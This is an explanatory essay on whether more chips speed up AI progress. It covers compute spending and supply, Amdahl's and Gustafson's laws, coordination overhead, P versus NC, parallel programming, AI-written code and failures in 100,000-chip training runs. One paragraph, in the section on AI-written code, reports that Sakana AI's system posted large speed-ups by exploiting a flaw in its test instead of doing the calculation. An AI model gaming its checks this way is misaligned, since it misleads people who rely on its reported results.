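Prices could well go on rising. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a given AI model is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people want at current prices is growing about tenfold. The demand estimate is very uncertain because it relies on figures such as Google's token counts, which come from models of unknown size. Epoch also found that the chips available in late 2025 could probably have met all the demand for short requests. A shortage is more likely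 for long requests, such as those from AI agents that write software, and an AI that does research would probably make long requests too.

### Why capital spending doesn't give the elasticity

The simplest way to estimate how much computing power money buys would be to compare total spending with total computing power. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025, so the planned increase to $725 billion is 77%. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. On these figures, the elasticity of computing power with respect to spending would be about 1.6, so computing power would seem to rise more than proportionally with spending.

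Most of the gap comes from better chips. Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100 equivalents", based on each chip's peak operations per second. Google's own AI chip, the seventh-generation TPU, counts as about 2.3 H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of TPUs shipped that were made with the chip company Broadcom rose by about 65%, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Buyers would have got this improvement even if they had spent the same amount.

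Adjusting for the improvement in computing power per dollar makes the elasticity seem to be 1, but this result is close to being true by definition. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Dividing the growth in computing power, 2.5, by 1.4 gives about 1.8, almost exactly the growth in spending. However, the computing power people buy always equals the money they spend multiplied by the computing power they get per dollar. If the boom in demand has kept prices high, computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than it otherwise would have, and the figure of 1.4 already includes the effect the calculation is meant to find.

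The two totals also cover different things. Capital spending includes land, buildings, power equipment and networks, and things unrelated to AI. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* puts the cost of a site with 100,000 H100s at about $49,000 per chip, of which only about $34,000 is for the servers. Epoch's figure includes computing power bought by customers all over the world, not just these four companies.

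Delivery also takes time. A company that starts a data centre this year may pay for the land and building now and install the chips next year. Epoch's growth figure uses Nvidia's sales up to July 2026, which included none of its new Rubin chips. Shilov reports that the Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in the following quarter. A comparison that ended three months later could give a noticeably different result even if a dollar still bought the same amount.

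To measure the elasticity properly, an economist would need to find buyers who spent more for reasons unrelated to chip supply and compare what they got with what they would have got otherwise. The totals for 2025 and 2026 don't allow that comparison, because demand, technology and factory capacity all grew at once. They do rule out a fixed supply over periods of a year or more, since chipmakers delivered far more computing power each year, partly because spending grew.

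### What happens when spending stops growing

Much of the recent growth in computing power depends on budgets that can't keep growing at the same rate. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the computing power of the largest AI training systems grew about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost of a leading system rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, or about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which is just about plausible according to the essay, and $770 billion in 2030, which is not plausible unless AI has become far more valuable by then.

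If spending levels off, growth would come only from improvements in computing power per dollar, which increases by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The computing power of the largest system would then double about every two years, instead of every six or seven months. The essay's forecast is a 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years.

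Some commenters think the essay exaggerates the slowdown. One expects Nvidia's margins to shrink, which would cut the cost of a data centre with its chips by 30–60%, but only once. The reply is that even a 60% saving amounts to less than three years of progress at 1.4 times a year. Another starts from chip supply instead of budgets. If factories produce 1.3 times as many chips each year and each chip gets 1.2 times better, computing power grows 1.56 times a year, and the same 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years. That requires chipmakers to keep expanding for almost two decades after their customers' budgets stop growing, presumably at ever lower prices.

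Spending had not levelled off by late 2026. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised its forecast for revenue growth in the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%. But the money is becoming harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings to keep up the pace.

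AI progress would probably not slow down at once. One commenter expects a delay of two or three years, because researchers need time to learn to use much larger systems and can keep finding better algorithms with the chips they have. An AI that earned enough could also restart the growth in spending, as in the funding loop described earlier. But during a six-month takeoff, improvements in price-performance would increase the computing power a fixed budget buys by less than a fifth. A project that needed more would have to outbid other users for their chips or get more work out of its own.

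## How much faster does a program run on more processors, and what does it cost to make it parallel?

Extra processors can finish the same job sooner or do a bigger job in the same time. If a twentieth of a program can't be split up, a hundred processors finish it only about 17 times faster than one. But if the job grows with the machine, a hundred processors can do about 95 times as much work.

### Finishing the same job sooner

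Suppose a program takes an hour on one processor. Programmers can divide most of the work among several processors, but a share s of the hour, the serial fraction, has to run on one. With N processors, the serial part still takes s hours and the rest takes (1 − s)/N hours. The speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

This formula is Amdahl's law. If the serial fraction is 5%, three minutes of a one-hour program can't be split between processors. A hundred processors get through the other 57 minutes in 34 seconds, so the program finishes in just over three and a half minutes, 16.8 times faster than on one processor. Another hundred processors save only 17 more seconds, which raises the speed-up to 18.3. No number of processors can bring the time below three minutes, so the speed-up never exceeds 20.

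The formula also gives the elasticity of speed with respect to processors, which equals the share of the current running time spent on the divisible part. On one processor that share is 95%, so the first few extra processors bring almost proportional gains. On 100 processors it is 34 seconds out of 214, so the elasticity is only 0.16. Higher chip prices reduce the return on money further. In the earlier example of a large buyer, doubling the budget bought 1.6 times as many chips, and going from 100 chips to 160 would make this program about 6% faster.

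The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) made the argument without a formula. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in everyday computing jobs were "data management housekeeping", and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. He thought a machine built for one purpose might halve it but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Since housekeeping seemed to be sequential, parallel processors could raise total output by a factor of five to seven at most.

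Amdahl also compared buying a second processor with buying a larger single computer. Two processors sharing a memory needed about 2.2 times the hardware of one, because of the switches between them, and gave about 1.8 times the performance. Price data from the time suggested that a single computer with twice the hardware would be four times as fast, although he admitted that it was hard to know how to use the extra hardware. Buyers no longer have that alternative, because processor clock speeds have risen little since the mid-2000s and most of the extra arithmetic in newer chips comes from doing more operations at once.

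### Doing a bigger job in the same time

Twenty-one years later, John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories objected in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) that people rarely buy a bigger computer to run the same job. They use it to simulate something in finer detail, and are willing to wait as long as before. He therefore kept the running time fixed and let the job grow.

Suppose a job takes an hour on N processors, and a share s′ of that hour goes on serial work. A single processor would need s′ hours for the serial part and (1 − s′)N hours for everything the N processors did side by side. So the machine does

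scaled speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′)N

times as much work as one processor could do in the hour. Gustafson credits this formula to his colleague E. Barsis. With a serial share of 5%, 100 processors do about 95 times the work and 200 do about 190 times.

| Processors | Same job: speed-up | Same job: elasticity | Bigger job: work done per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.66 | 9.6 |
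| 100 | 16.8 | 0.16 | 95 |
| 200 | 18.3 | 0.09 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 950 |

Gustafson had measurements to support this. His team ran three physical simulations on a 1,024-processor machine and got scaled speed-ups of 1,021 for stress in a beam, 1,020 for surface waves and 1,016 for an unstable fluid. The serial fractions of these programs were 0.4–0.8%, so by Amdahl's formula the same machine could not have run a job of fixed size more than about 110 to 200 times faster. The scaled speed-ups were higher because loading the program and other serial work took no longer when the simulation got larger.

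The Sandia team's formula is consistent with Amdahl's law, although *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) describes newspaper stories from the time suggesting that the team had disproved it. The two formulas use the same arithmetic but measure the serial share on different machines. Three minutes of serial work is 5% of an hour-long run on 100 processors, but only about 0.05% of the 95 hours that one processor would need. Putting 0.05% into Amdahl's formula also gives a speed-up of about 95.

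The two men disagreed about which jobs people want to run. Gustafson thought researchers should measure speed-up by letting the problem grow with the machine. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) points out that some users have problems that don't grow, so they only care about finishing sooner. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008) notes that truly linear speed-up has been hard to achieve in practice, even for jobs that do grow.

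### Which law fits which use of chips

This argument applies differently to the four uses of extra chips. Running more copies of an AI is the easiest to parallelise, because each copy is a separate job and the serial share is close to zero.

Making one copy of an AI think faster means doing a fixed amount of work in less time, so Amdahl's law applies. Fodor's objection about parallelisation is strongest in this case.

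A larger training run is closer to Gustafson's case. The company trains a bigger model or uses more data, and still accepts a wait of several months. But if it wants to train the same model in a week instead of three months, the amount of work is fixed and adding processors helps less.

A lab that tests more ideas in parallel has a bigger job, but when each experiment depends on the result of the last, the lab has a series of fixed-size jobs.

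Adding chips to the same project can therefore improve its performance proportionally by one measure and hardly at all by another. Both measures matter during a takeoff. The amount of research that AIs do in a month may grow with the number of chips, but the time between generations of AI depends partly on jobs that have to finish before the next step can start.

### The longest chain of steps

Amdahl's law treats a program as one part that can't be split at all and another that can be split without limit, but real programs don't divide so neatly. A program's serial depth gives a more exact limit on speedup. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before.

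Suppose a program adds up 1,024 numbers. One processor needs 1,023 additions. With 512 processors, the program can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing after ten rounds. Each round needs the results of the one before, so the serial depth is ten and the speed-up can't exceed about 102, even with 512 processors. In general, the running time is at least the serial depth, and at least the total number of steps divided by the number of processors.

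Serial depth depends on the method as well as the problem. A program that adds the same numbers one at a time to a running total has a depth of 1,023, and extra processors don't speed it up. Changing the order of the additions removes almost all of that depth.

AI researchers made a similar change when they moved from recurrent neural networks, once the standard way of processing language, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. A recurrent network reads a text one word after another, and each step needs the result of the last. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which is partly why researchers adopted the design. The serial fraction of today's programs is therefore not necessarily a permanent limit on AI.

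But transformers still write one token at a time. Each token depends on the tokens before it, and for each token, every layer of the network needs the output of the layer below. Suppose a model has 100 layers and writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem. It has to run a million steps in sequence. If each step takes at least ten microseconds, including the time to pass results between chips, the answer takes at least ten seconds, however many chips the model runs on.

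This limit may still be far above human speed. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, a person would need 100 minutes to think through 10,000 tokens, so the model in this example could be up to 600 times faster. A project that starts well below the limit could gain a lot of speed from extra chips before reaching it. The project could also shorten the chain, for instance by using a model that has fewer layers or needs fewer tokens to reach an answer.

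### When more processors slow a job down

By Amdahl's law, an extra processor always helps at least a little. In practice, it can make things worse, because processors that work on the same job have to share resources and keep each other informed. The performance specialist Neil Gunther added this to the formula in 1993. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) gives his universal scalability law as

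speed-up = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

The α term represents contention, the time processors spend waiting for something only one of them can use at a time. The β term represents the delay in keeping their copies of the data consistent. It contains N(N − 1) because each processor may have to exchange information with all the others, which means up to 90 exchanges for ten processors and 9,900 for a hundred. If β is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, with α as the serial fraction.

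Even a tiny β matters once N is large. If α is 5%, as before, and β is one ten-thousandth, the speed-up peaks at about 14.4 with 97 processors. It falls to 13.4 with 200 processors and to 6.6 with 1,000, which is less than the speed-up from ten.

*Getting in the Zone* sorts jobs by which terms apply to them. Neither term applies to searching a large amount of text in parallel, so that job scales linearly. The first applies to jobs in which processors must wait their turn to change shared data. Both apply to a group of machines that must keep agreeing on the state of an application.

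The steep fall depends on the assumption that coordination overhead grows with the square of the number of processors. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) describes this as the idea underlying Gunther's law, and extends it to groups of robots, which can also get in each other's way. But engineers can often avoid such steep growth. For instance, they can combine results from 1,000 processors through a tree of pairs, as in the addition example, so that the number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of the number of processors. Companies that train AI on many thousands of chips use methods of this kind for communication between chips.

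A project can also stop adding processors to a job once the job reaches its peak speed, and use its remaining chips for other jobs, such as running more copies. Coordination overhead therefore limits how fast one job runs, but it doesn't make a larger budget harmful.

### Are some problems inherently sequential?

Better programming can reduce a program's serial fraction, but some problems may have no good parallel method. Computer scientists study this by analysing how running time grows with input size.

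*Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) gives the standard definitions. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class NC contains the yes-or-no problems that a parallel machine can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. For an input of a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so a parallel method whose time grows as the square of the logarithm would need around 400 steps. Every problem in NC is also in P.

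A problem in P is P-complete if a parallel machine can quickly translate every other problem in P into it. The best-known example is the circuit value problem, which involves computing the output of a network of logic gates given its inputs. A fast parallel method for any P-complete problem would give fast parallel methods for every problem in P. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, so they regard P-complete problems as inherently sequential.

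To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose you want to find the largest group in a social network in which everyone has at least three friends within the group. The obvious method is to remove everyone with fewer than three friends, then anyone this leaves with too few, and so on until nobody else has to go. In a bad case, each removal triggers just one more, in a long chain. Researchers proved in 1984 that the general problem is P-complete, according to *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Graph Degeneracy and k-Core Decomposition* (Blin, Couto and colleagues, 2026).

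#### The conjecture is still open

The belief that such problems are inherently sequential rests on the unproved conjecture that P and NC are different. In November 2026, Blin and colleagues wrote that even a weaker question is open, namely whether a parallel method could beat a single processor on the circuit value problem by a factor that grows as some power of the input size, however small. With a polynomial number of processors, the best speed-up they cite for sequential programs in general grows only as the logarithm of the input size.

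Older sources can't show that the conjecture is still open, because AI systems settled several famous questions in neighbouring areas in the autumn of 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question, which asks roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the titles of the 40 groups of theoretical computer science results in OpenAI's October release, and P versus NC is not among them. A proof that P and NP are different would not settle P versus NC either, since P could still equal NC.

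Experts disagree about how soon such questions will be settled. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), doesn't expect "man or machine" to prove whether P equals NP in his lifetime. A proof that they differ would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, and he thinks nobody has a good way to do that. A proof that P differs from NC would likewise have to rule out every fast parallel method. Aaronson, however, now feels that a proof separating P from NP is not far off.

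Widely held beliefs of this kind can be false. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, after many researchers had built results on it. In response, Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs.

#### How much it would matter for AI

Even if the conjecture is true, it limits AI less than the phrase "inherently sequential" suggests. NC sets a very high standard, and a problem outside it might still run a thousand times faster on a thousand processors, which would be enough for most purposes. The definitions also concern worst cases. A second processor can't speed up a network of a billion gates arranged in one long chain. But if the gates are arranged in 100 layers of ten million, a parallel machine can compute all the gates in a layer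 at the same time, and neural networks are layered in this way.

An approximate answer is sometimes much easier to find in parallel than an exact one. Blin and colleagues note that, in the problem about groups of friends, a fast parallel method can estimate to within a factor of slightly more than two the highest number of friends for which such a group exists. No fast parallel method can do better than a factor of two unless P equals NC. A good approximation will often be enough for an AI that plans or predicts.

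Finally, some problems may have fast parallel methods that nobody has found yet. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a case from June 2026. The task is to pair up the members of two groups so that everyone gets a partner they are willing to accept. Five researchers showed that this problem is in NC, which had been an open question since the 1980s. Nobody had shown the problem to be P-complete, so the result doesn't count against the conjecture. It does show that a fast parallel method can exist even if people have failed to find one for forty years.

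Fodor is therefore right that nobody can guarantee the key algorithms of a future AI will run well in parallel. But the theory gives no particular reason to think they won't, and developers have a strong incentive to choose algorithms that do.

### Why parallel software takes work

Fodor also objects that good parallel software takes a long time to write, even when a parallel method exists. The programmer first has to find pieces of work that don't depend on each other. Amdahl pointed out that this is harder in real problems than in textbook ones. In a simulation of a physical object, the edges may be irregular, the material may vary from place to place, and some points may need far more calculation than others, so many processors sit idle until the slowest one finishes. He estimated that such irregularities made parallel machines roughly three to ten times slower than on a simplified version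 of the problem.

The pieces are rarely completely independent, so the program also needs synchronisation code to make processors wait for each other at the right moments. I-Connect007 reports that Fractal, a system from MIT, handles this automatically. The programmer adds a line to each subroutine that can run in parallel, which typically makes a program a few per cent longer. Writing the synchronisation by hand often adds far more code.

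Mistakes in synchronisation cause errors that depend on timing. Suppose two processors each have to add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. If one finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 7. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, both write 6, and one addition is lost. The program may work correctly a million times and fail on the next run. Adding code to record what the program is doing can hide the error, because the extra code changes the timing.

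#### How much comes from parallelism?

A program's speed also depends on how well it suits the chip it runs on, and this can matter more than how many processors it uses. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, took a simple Python program that multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers) and rewrote it in stages until it ran about 60,000 times faster on the same computer. Dividing the work among the computer's 18 cores (the separate processors within its chips) can account for a factor of about 18. The remaining factor of more than 3,000 came from using each core better.

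A table from an MIT course shows the gain from each step in a very similar exercise that made the program about 53,000 times faster. Some rows here combine two steps.

| Change to the program | Running time in seconds | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original Python program | 21,042 | |
| Rewrite it in C, a language closer to the hardware | 1,156 | 18 times |
| Read the numbers in the order in which memory stores them | 178 | 6.5 times |
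| Turn on the compiler's optimisations | 54.6 | 3.3 times |
| Divide the work among 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 times |
| Break the matrices into blocks that fit in fast memory | 1.30 | 2.3 times |
| Use instructions that handle several numbers at once | 0.39 | 3.3 times |

Georgia Tech (2024) notes in slides on the same example that the program used only one of the 18 cores before the work was split. The 53,000-fold gain is nearly 16 doublings. The extra cores supplied just over four of them, and the instructions in the last row, which are a form of parallelism inside each core, added nearly two more. The remaining ten or so did not come from either kind of parallelism.

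This both supports and weakens Fodor's objection. Software can waste nearly all of a machine's power, and fixing it takes skill. But dividing the work was one of the simplest steps, because each number in the result can be calculated without knowing the others. Matrix multiplication also makes up most of the computation in neural networks. In the MIT exercise, a ready-made Intel library took 0.41 seconds, almost as fast as the hand-tuned program. A project that uses such libraries gets most of these gains without writing the code.

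### Could an AI improve its own parallel software?

Fodor thinks an AI's limited hardware would hold back its efforts to write better parallel software. That depends on how limited the hardware is. Suppose the AI needs to write 100 million tokens to design, test and correct a thousand versions of an important program. A single copy working at the human rate assumed earlier, 53 million tokens a year, would take almost two years. A project with chips for a thousand copies could divide the versions among them and finish in about 17 hours.

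The objection therefore applies to an AI in a basement that can run only one slow copy of itself, but much less to a company that has just finished a large training run and can use the same chips to run copies of the trained model.

Testing parallel code may be a more serious obstacle than writing it. An AI can test single-chip code on one chip, often in seconds, but some errors and delays appear only when a program runs on the full number of chips. If a company has to test 50 versions one after another on its whole cluster, and each test takes an hour, the tests take more than two days, and nothing else can run meanwhile. Running more copies of the AI doesn't shorten that time, although better simulations of the cluster might reduce the number of tests.

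#### AlphaEvolve and other AI-written code

AI systems were already improving this kind of software before anyone called them human-level. In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the models then build on the best ones. It found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models, which made that code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google said this kind of work had taken expert engineers weeks and now took days of automated experiments.

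Amdahl's law also explains the gap between 23% and 1%, because speeding up one part of a program leaves the rest as slow as before. The two figures imply that the improved code took up about 5% of the training time, so even if AlphaEvolve had made that code infinitely fast, training would have taken only about 5% less time. At 1% a time, halving the training time would take about 70 such improvements.

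AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used piece of transformer code, by up to 32.5%, and its rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. That 0.7% is a lot of computers, but none of these gains is nearly large enough to cause an intelligence explosion by itself. Experts had already tuned the code, which left little room for improvement. In the MIT exercise, the final program used about 42% of the machine's peak capacity, so further tuning of the same calculation could have made it at most 2.4 times faster.

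Untuned code can be sped up much more than tuned code, and AI researchers write a lot of it when they try new ideas. An AI that could make a rough program efficient overnight would let researchers test more ideas on the same chips. This may speed up research more than cutting another 1% from the training time of an existing model.

The automatic tests have to be reliable, though. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote code for Nvidia's chips and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Users soon found that some of the fastest programs had exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the calculation, and the company acknowledged the mistake. On KernelBench, a set of 250 programming tasks published the same month, the best models of the time wrote correct code that was at least as fast as a standard library in fewer than 20% of the tasks. Models have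 improved a lot since then, so this figure is a poor guide to what they can do now.

#### Faster algorithms in theory and in practice

An AI could also look for a method that needs fewer steps, instead of tuning the one it has. AI systems made progress on this in 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI proved that the minimum number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4. With the school method, the number of steps grows as n to the power 3. For matrices with 10,000 rows, this difference in power corresponds to a factor of 1,000.

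This does not make AI a thousand times faster. Calculations of this kind ignore constant factors, and a method with a lower power may do so much extra work at each step that it is faster only on tables larger than anyone will ever use. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of the results OpenAI released in October, which included the method with power 9/4. He expects some of the results to have practical value once people understand the ideas behind them.

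A result by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song shows the same gap between theory and practice. They found a method that connects all the points of a network at the lowest total cost and runs in time proportional to the network's size. Computer scientists had sought such a method for decades, and the three say that AI supplied the main ideas. The practical gain is probably small, because the best earlier method was slower only by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network that could exist.

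OpenAI's proof that no method of multiplying matrices can have a power below 9/4 also limits how much an AI can gain by searching for better methods. To save more than that, an AI would need a design that uses fewer or smaller matrix multiplications.

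## How well does the training of large AI models use more chips?

Extra chips let a developer train a larger model in the same few months. Companies already do this with 100,000 chips or more, and lose roughly 15–20% of training time to failures. Using extra chips to finish the same run sooner is harder, because a run is a long series of steps that each depend on the one before.

### One training step

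A language model consists of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Each training step uses a new batch of text, often several million tokens. In the forward pass, the text goes through the layers in order and the model predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the computer works from the last layer to the first to calculate the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the errors. The computer then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the errors, and the next step begins.

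A training step takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 1 trillion parameters and a batch of 4 million tokens therefore needs about 2.4 × 10^19 operations per step. According to *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), Nvidia's GB200 chip can do at most 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so one chip would need at least 2.7 hours per step. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.75 million steps, or more than 1,100 years on one chip.

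### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest method is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups combine their gradients so that every copy makes the same change. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, show that each copy needs to receive at most two numbers per parameter, however many copies there are. For the trillion-parameter model, that is up to 2 trillion numbers, but only once per step.

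A model of this size doesn't fit on one chip, so developers also have to divide the model itself. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across several chips. Each chip calculates part of the layer's output, and the chips have to combine their results before the next calculation can start. They do this several times per layer in both the forward and backward passes, so they need very fast connections.

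Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Each station passes only its output to the next, which takes little communication. But the last station has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first has to wait for the backward pass to return. Developers cut the batch into slices to keep all the stations busy. With p stations and m slices, the simplest schedule leaves each station idle for this share of the time:

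idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With eight stations, the chips are idle 47% of the time with eight slices and 10% with 64. Newer schedules fill nearly all the gaps with calculations that no other station is waiting for. But if the slices are very thin, a chip may have to fetch the same parameters from memory for every slice. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs matrices with about 900 rows and columns to stay fully busy.

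Expert parallelism applies to models that have many alternative blocks, called experts, in each layer. The model sends each token to only one or a few experts, so it can have many parameters without using them all for every token. Different chips hold different experts, so tokens have to move between chips. If too many tokens go to the same expert, the other chips sit idle until that expert's chip finishes.

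Developers usually combine these methods, and the share of training time spent on communication depends on the model. *MCCL* (2026) gives figures for groups of 1,024 chips. With Meta's Llama 405B, communication for tensor parallelism took about 34% of the training time and communication for data parallelism took less than 1%. With DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, communication within expert-parallel groups took about 52%.

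#### Why communication grows with the number of chips

The work in a large matrix multiplication is like the volume of a block, and the data that chips have to exchange is like its surface. Cutting a cube in half along each dimension gives eight smaller cubes, each with an eighth of the volume but a quarter of the surface. A chip that handles one of the smaller cubes therefore communicates twice as much per unit of arithmetic. A larger model or batch makes the original block bigger, so more chips can share the work before communication becomes a problem.

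Once network capacity limits training, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the useful work per chip to fall roughly as the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. The elasticity of training with respect to chips is then two-thirds or three-quarters, so doubling the chips increases the work done about 1.6 or 1.7 times. Delays are a more serious limit than capacity, because more chips add nothing once each calculation takes no longer than the shortest possible delay.

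### How much of a chip's capacity goes into training?

Hardware utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes to useful work. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Meta in which about 98,000 H100s each did 450 trillion useful operations a second, about 45% of an H100's peak with 16-bit numbers.

Other developers get much lower utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for normal running on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. The Information reports that an internal memo at xAI, which had around 500,000 Nvidia chips, put the company's utilisation at about 11%.

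Extra chips bring diminishing returns if utilisation falls as the cluster grows, not merely if it is low. A company that gets 20% utilisation with 1,000 chips and still gets 20% with 100,000 does a hundred times as much useful work. In Meta's test, the work per chip was the same with 12 copies of the model as with 11, so the last 8,192 chips added their full share.

Buying chips in a hurry can also lower utilisation, because the buyer may end up with a mix of types. xAI built its Colossus 1 cluster from whatever chips it could get, which came to roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. Tom's Hardware, citing the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, reports that this mixture made the cluster inefficient for training. If faster and slower chips get equal shares of the work in a training step, the faster ones finish early and have to wait for the rest. A project that bought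 every chip it could find during a takeoff might have the same problem, although it could use the mismatched chips to run copies of its AI.

How well training uses more chips also depends on the model's design. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compared four training runs on 64 chips and found that the lowest utilisation was 69% of the highest. The comparison between designs changed when the researchers counted chip time instead of arithmetic operations. The design that learns most per operation may therefore not learn most in a month on the cluster.

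### Failures at 100,000 chips

In ordinary large training jobs, all the chips have to work at the same time. If one fails, the whole job stops and restarts from its last saved copy. *MoFa* (2025) cites Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours.

This is tolerable if restarts are quick. Salpekar and colleagues report that a later job on about 32,000 chips still spent 95–97% of its time training. With three times as many chips, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes. Restarts also took longer, up to ten minutes, partly because setting up connections took about 200 seconds with 98,000 chips, compared with 17 seconds with 16,000. A ten-minute restart leaves only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training.

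At that rate, three times the chips would do only about 1.4 times as much training, an elasticity of about 0.3. Fodor's objection fits this case well, because software that worked on one cluster worked badly on a larger one, and engineers had to redesign it.

Their redesign divided the chips into 12 groups of 8,192, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the other 11 continue after a short pause. The restarted group then copies the current parameters from a working one. In the full-scale test, losing and restoring a group stopped the whole job for about three minutes instead of ten. At the estimated failure rate, this gives an effective training time of 80%. Three times the chips then do about 2.5 times the training, which is an elasticity above 0.8.

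Meta could run only one short test at full scale, so it checked the effect on model quality using much smaller models on 256 chips. Even when the researchers stopped several groups at once for thousands of steps, the final models were about as good as usual.

Not all development has to wait for tests on the full cluster. Meta's engineers built a simulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates a job with 100,000 AI chips. They used it to find that the procedure for determining which groups of chips are healthy would take nine seconds. They cut this to 0.7 seconds before the cluster was ready, and the procedure later took the same time on the real chips. Meta also rewrote its communication software. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that this made training steps up to 12% faster and start-up as much as 11 times faster with 96,000 chips.

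#### The newest figures

*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, October 2026) describes the Ohio cluster on which Meta trained its Muse Wonder models. Meta got more than 85% of the possible training time in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. It got more than 90% in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns by attempting tasks. Training was interrupted about once every 47,000 chip-hours, and later changes lengthened that interval to more than 54,000.

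The Llama 3 figures work out to about one failure per 51,000 chip-hours, so individual chips have not become much more reliable. Developers have mainly got better at recovering from failures, and each new chip does more work between them.

This could become a serious problem for larger clusters. Meta plans to expand Prometheus to about a million chips that work in lockstep. At 54,000 chip-hours per interruption, a job using all of them would stop about every three minutes. A three-minute pause after each failure would leave almost no time for training. Salpekar and colleagues expect to halve the pause by fixing two faults they found in the test, but pauses would still take up about half the time. Meta would need more reliable chips, shorter pauses or a job that can lose a group of chips without stopping.

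Some faults make a chip give wrong answers while the job keeps running, which can spoil the model without warning. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that such faults occurred every week or two while it was training its Gemini models. On the 32,000-chip job at Meta, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers, and some of these investigations took days. An AI might find these faults faster than people do, but there would be more of them to find as the number of chips grew.

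### Training across several sites

One site may not have enough electricity for the largest training runs. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect chips in different regions.

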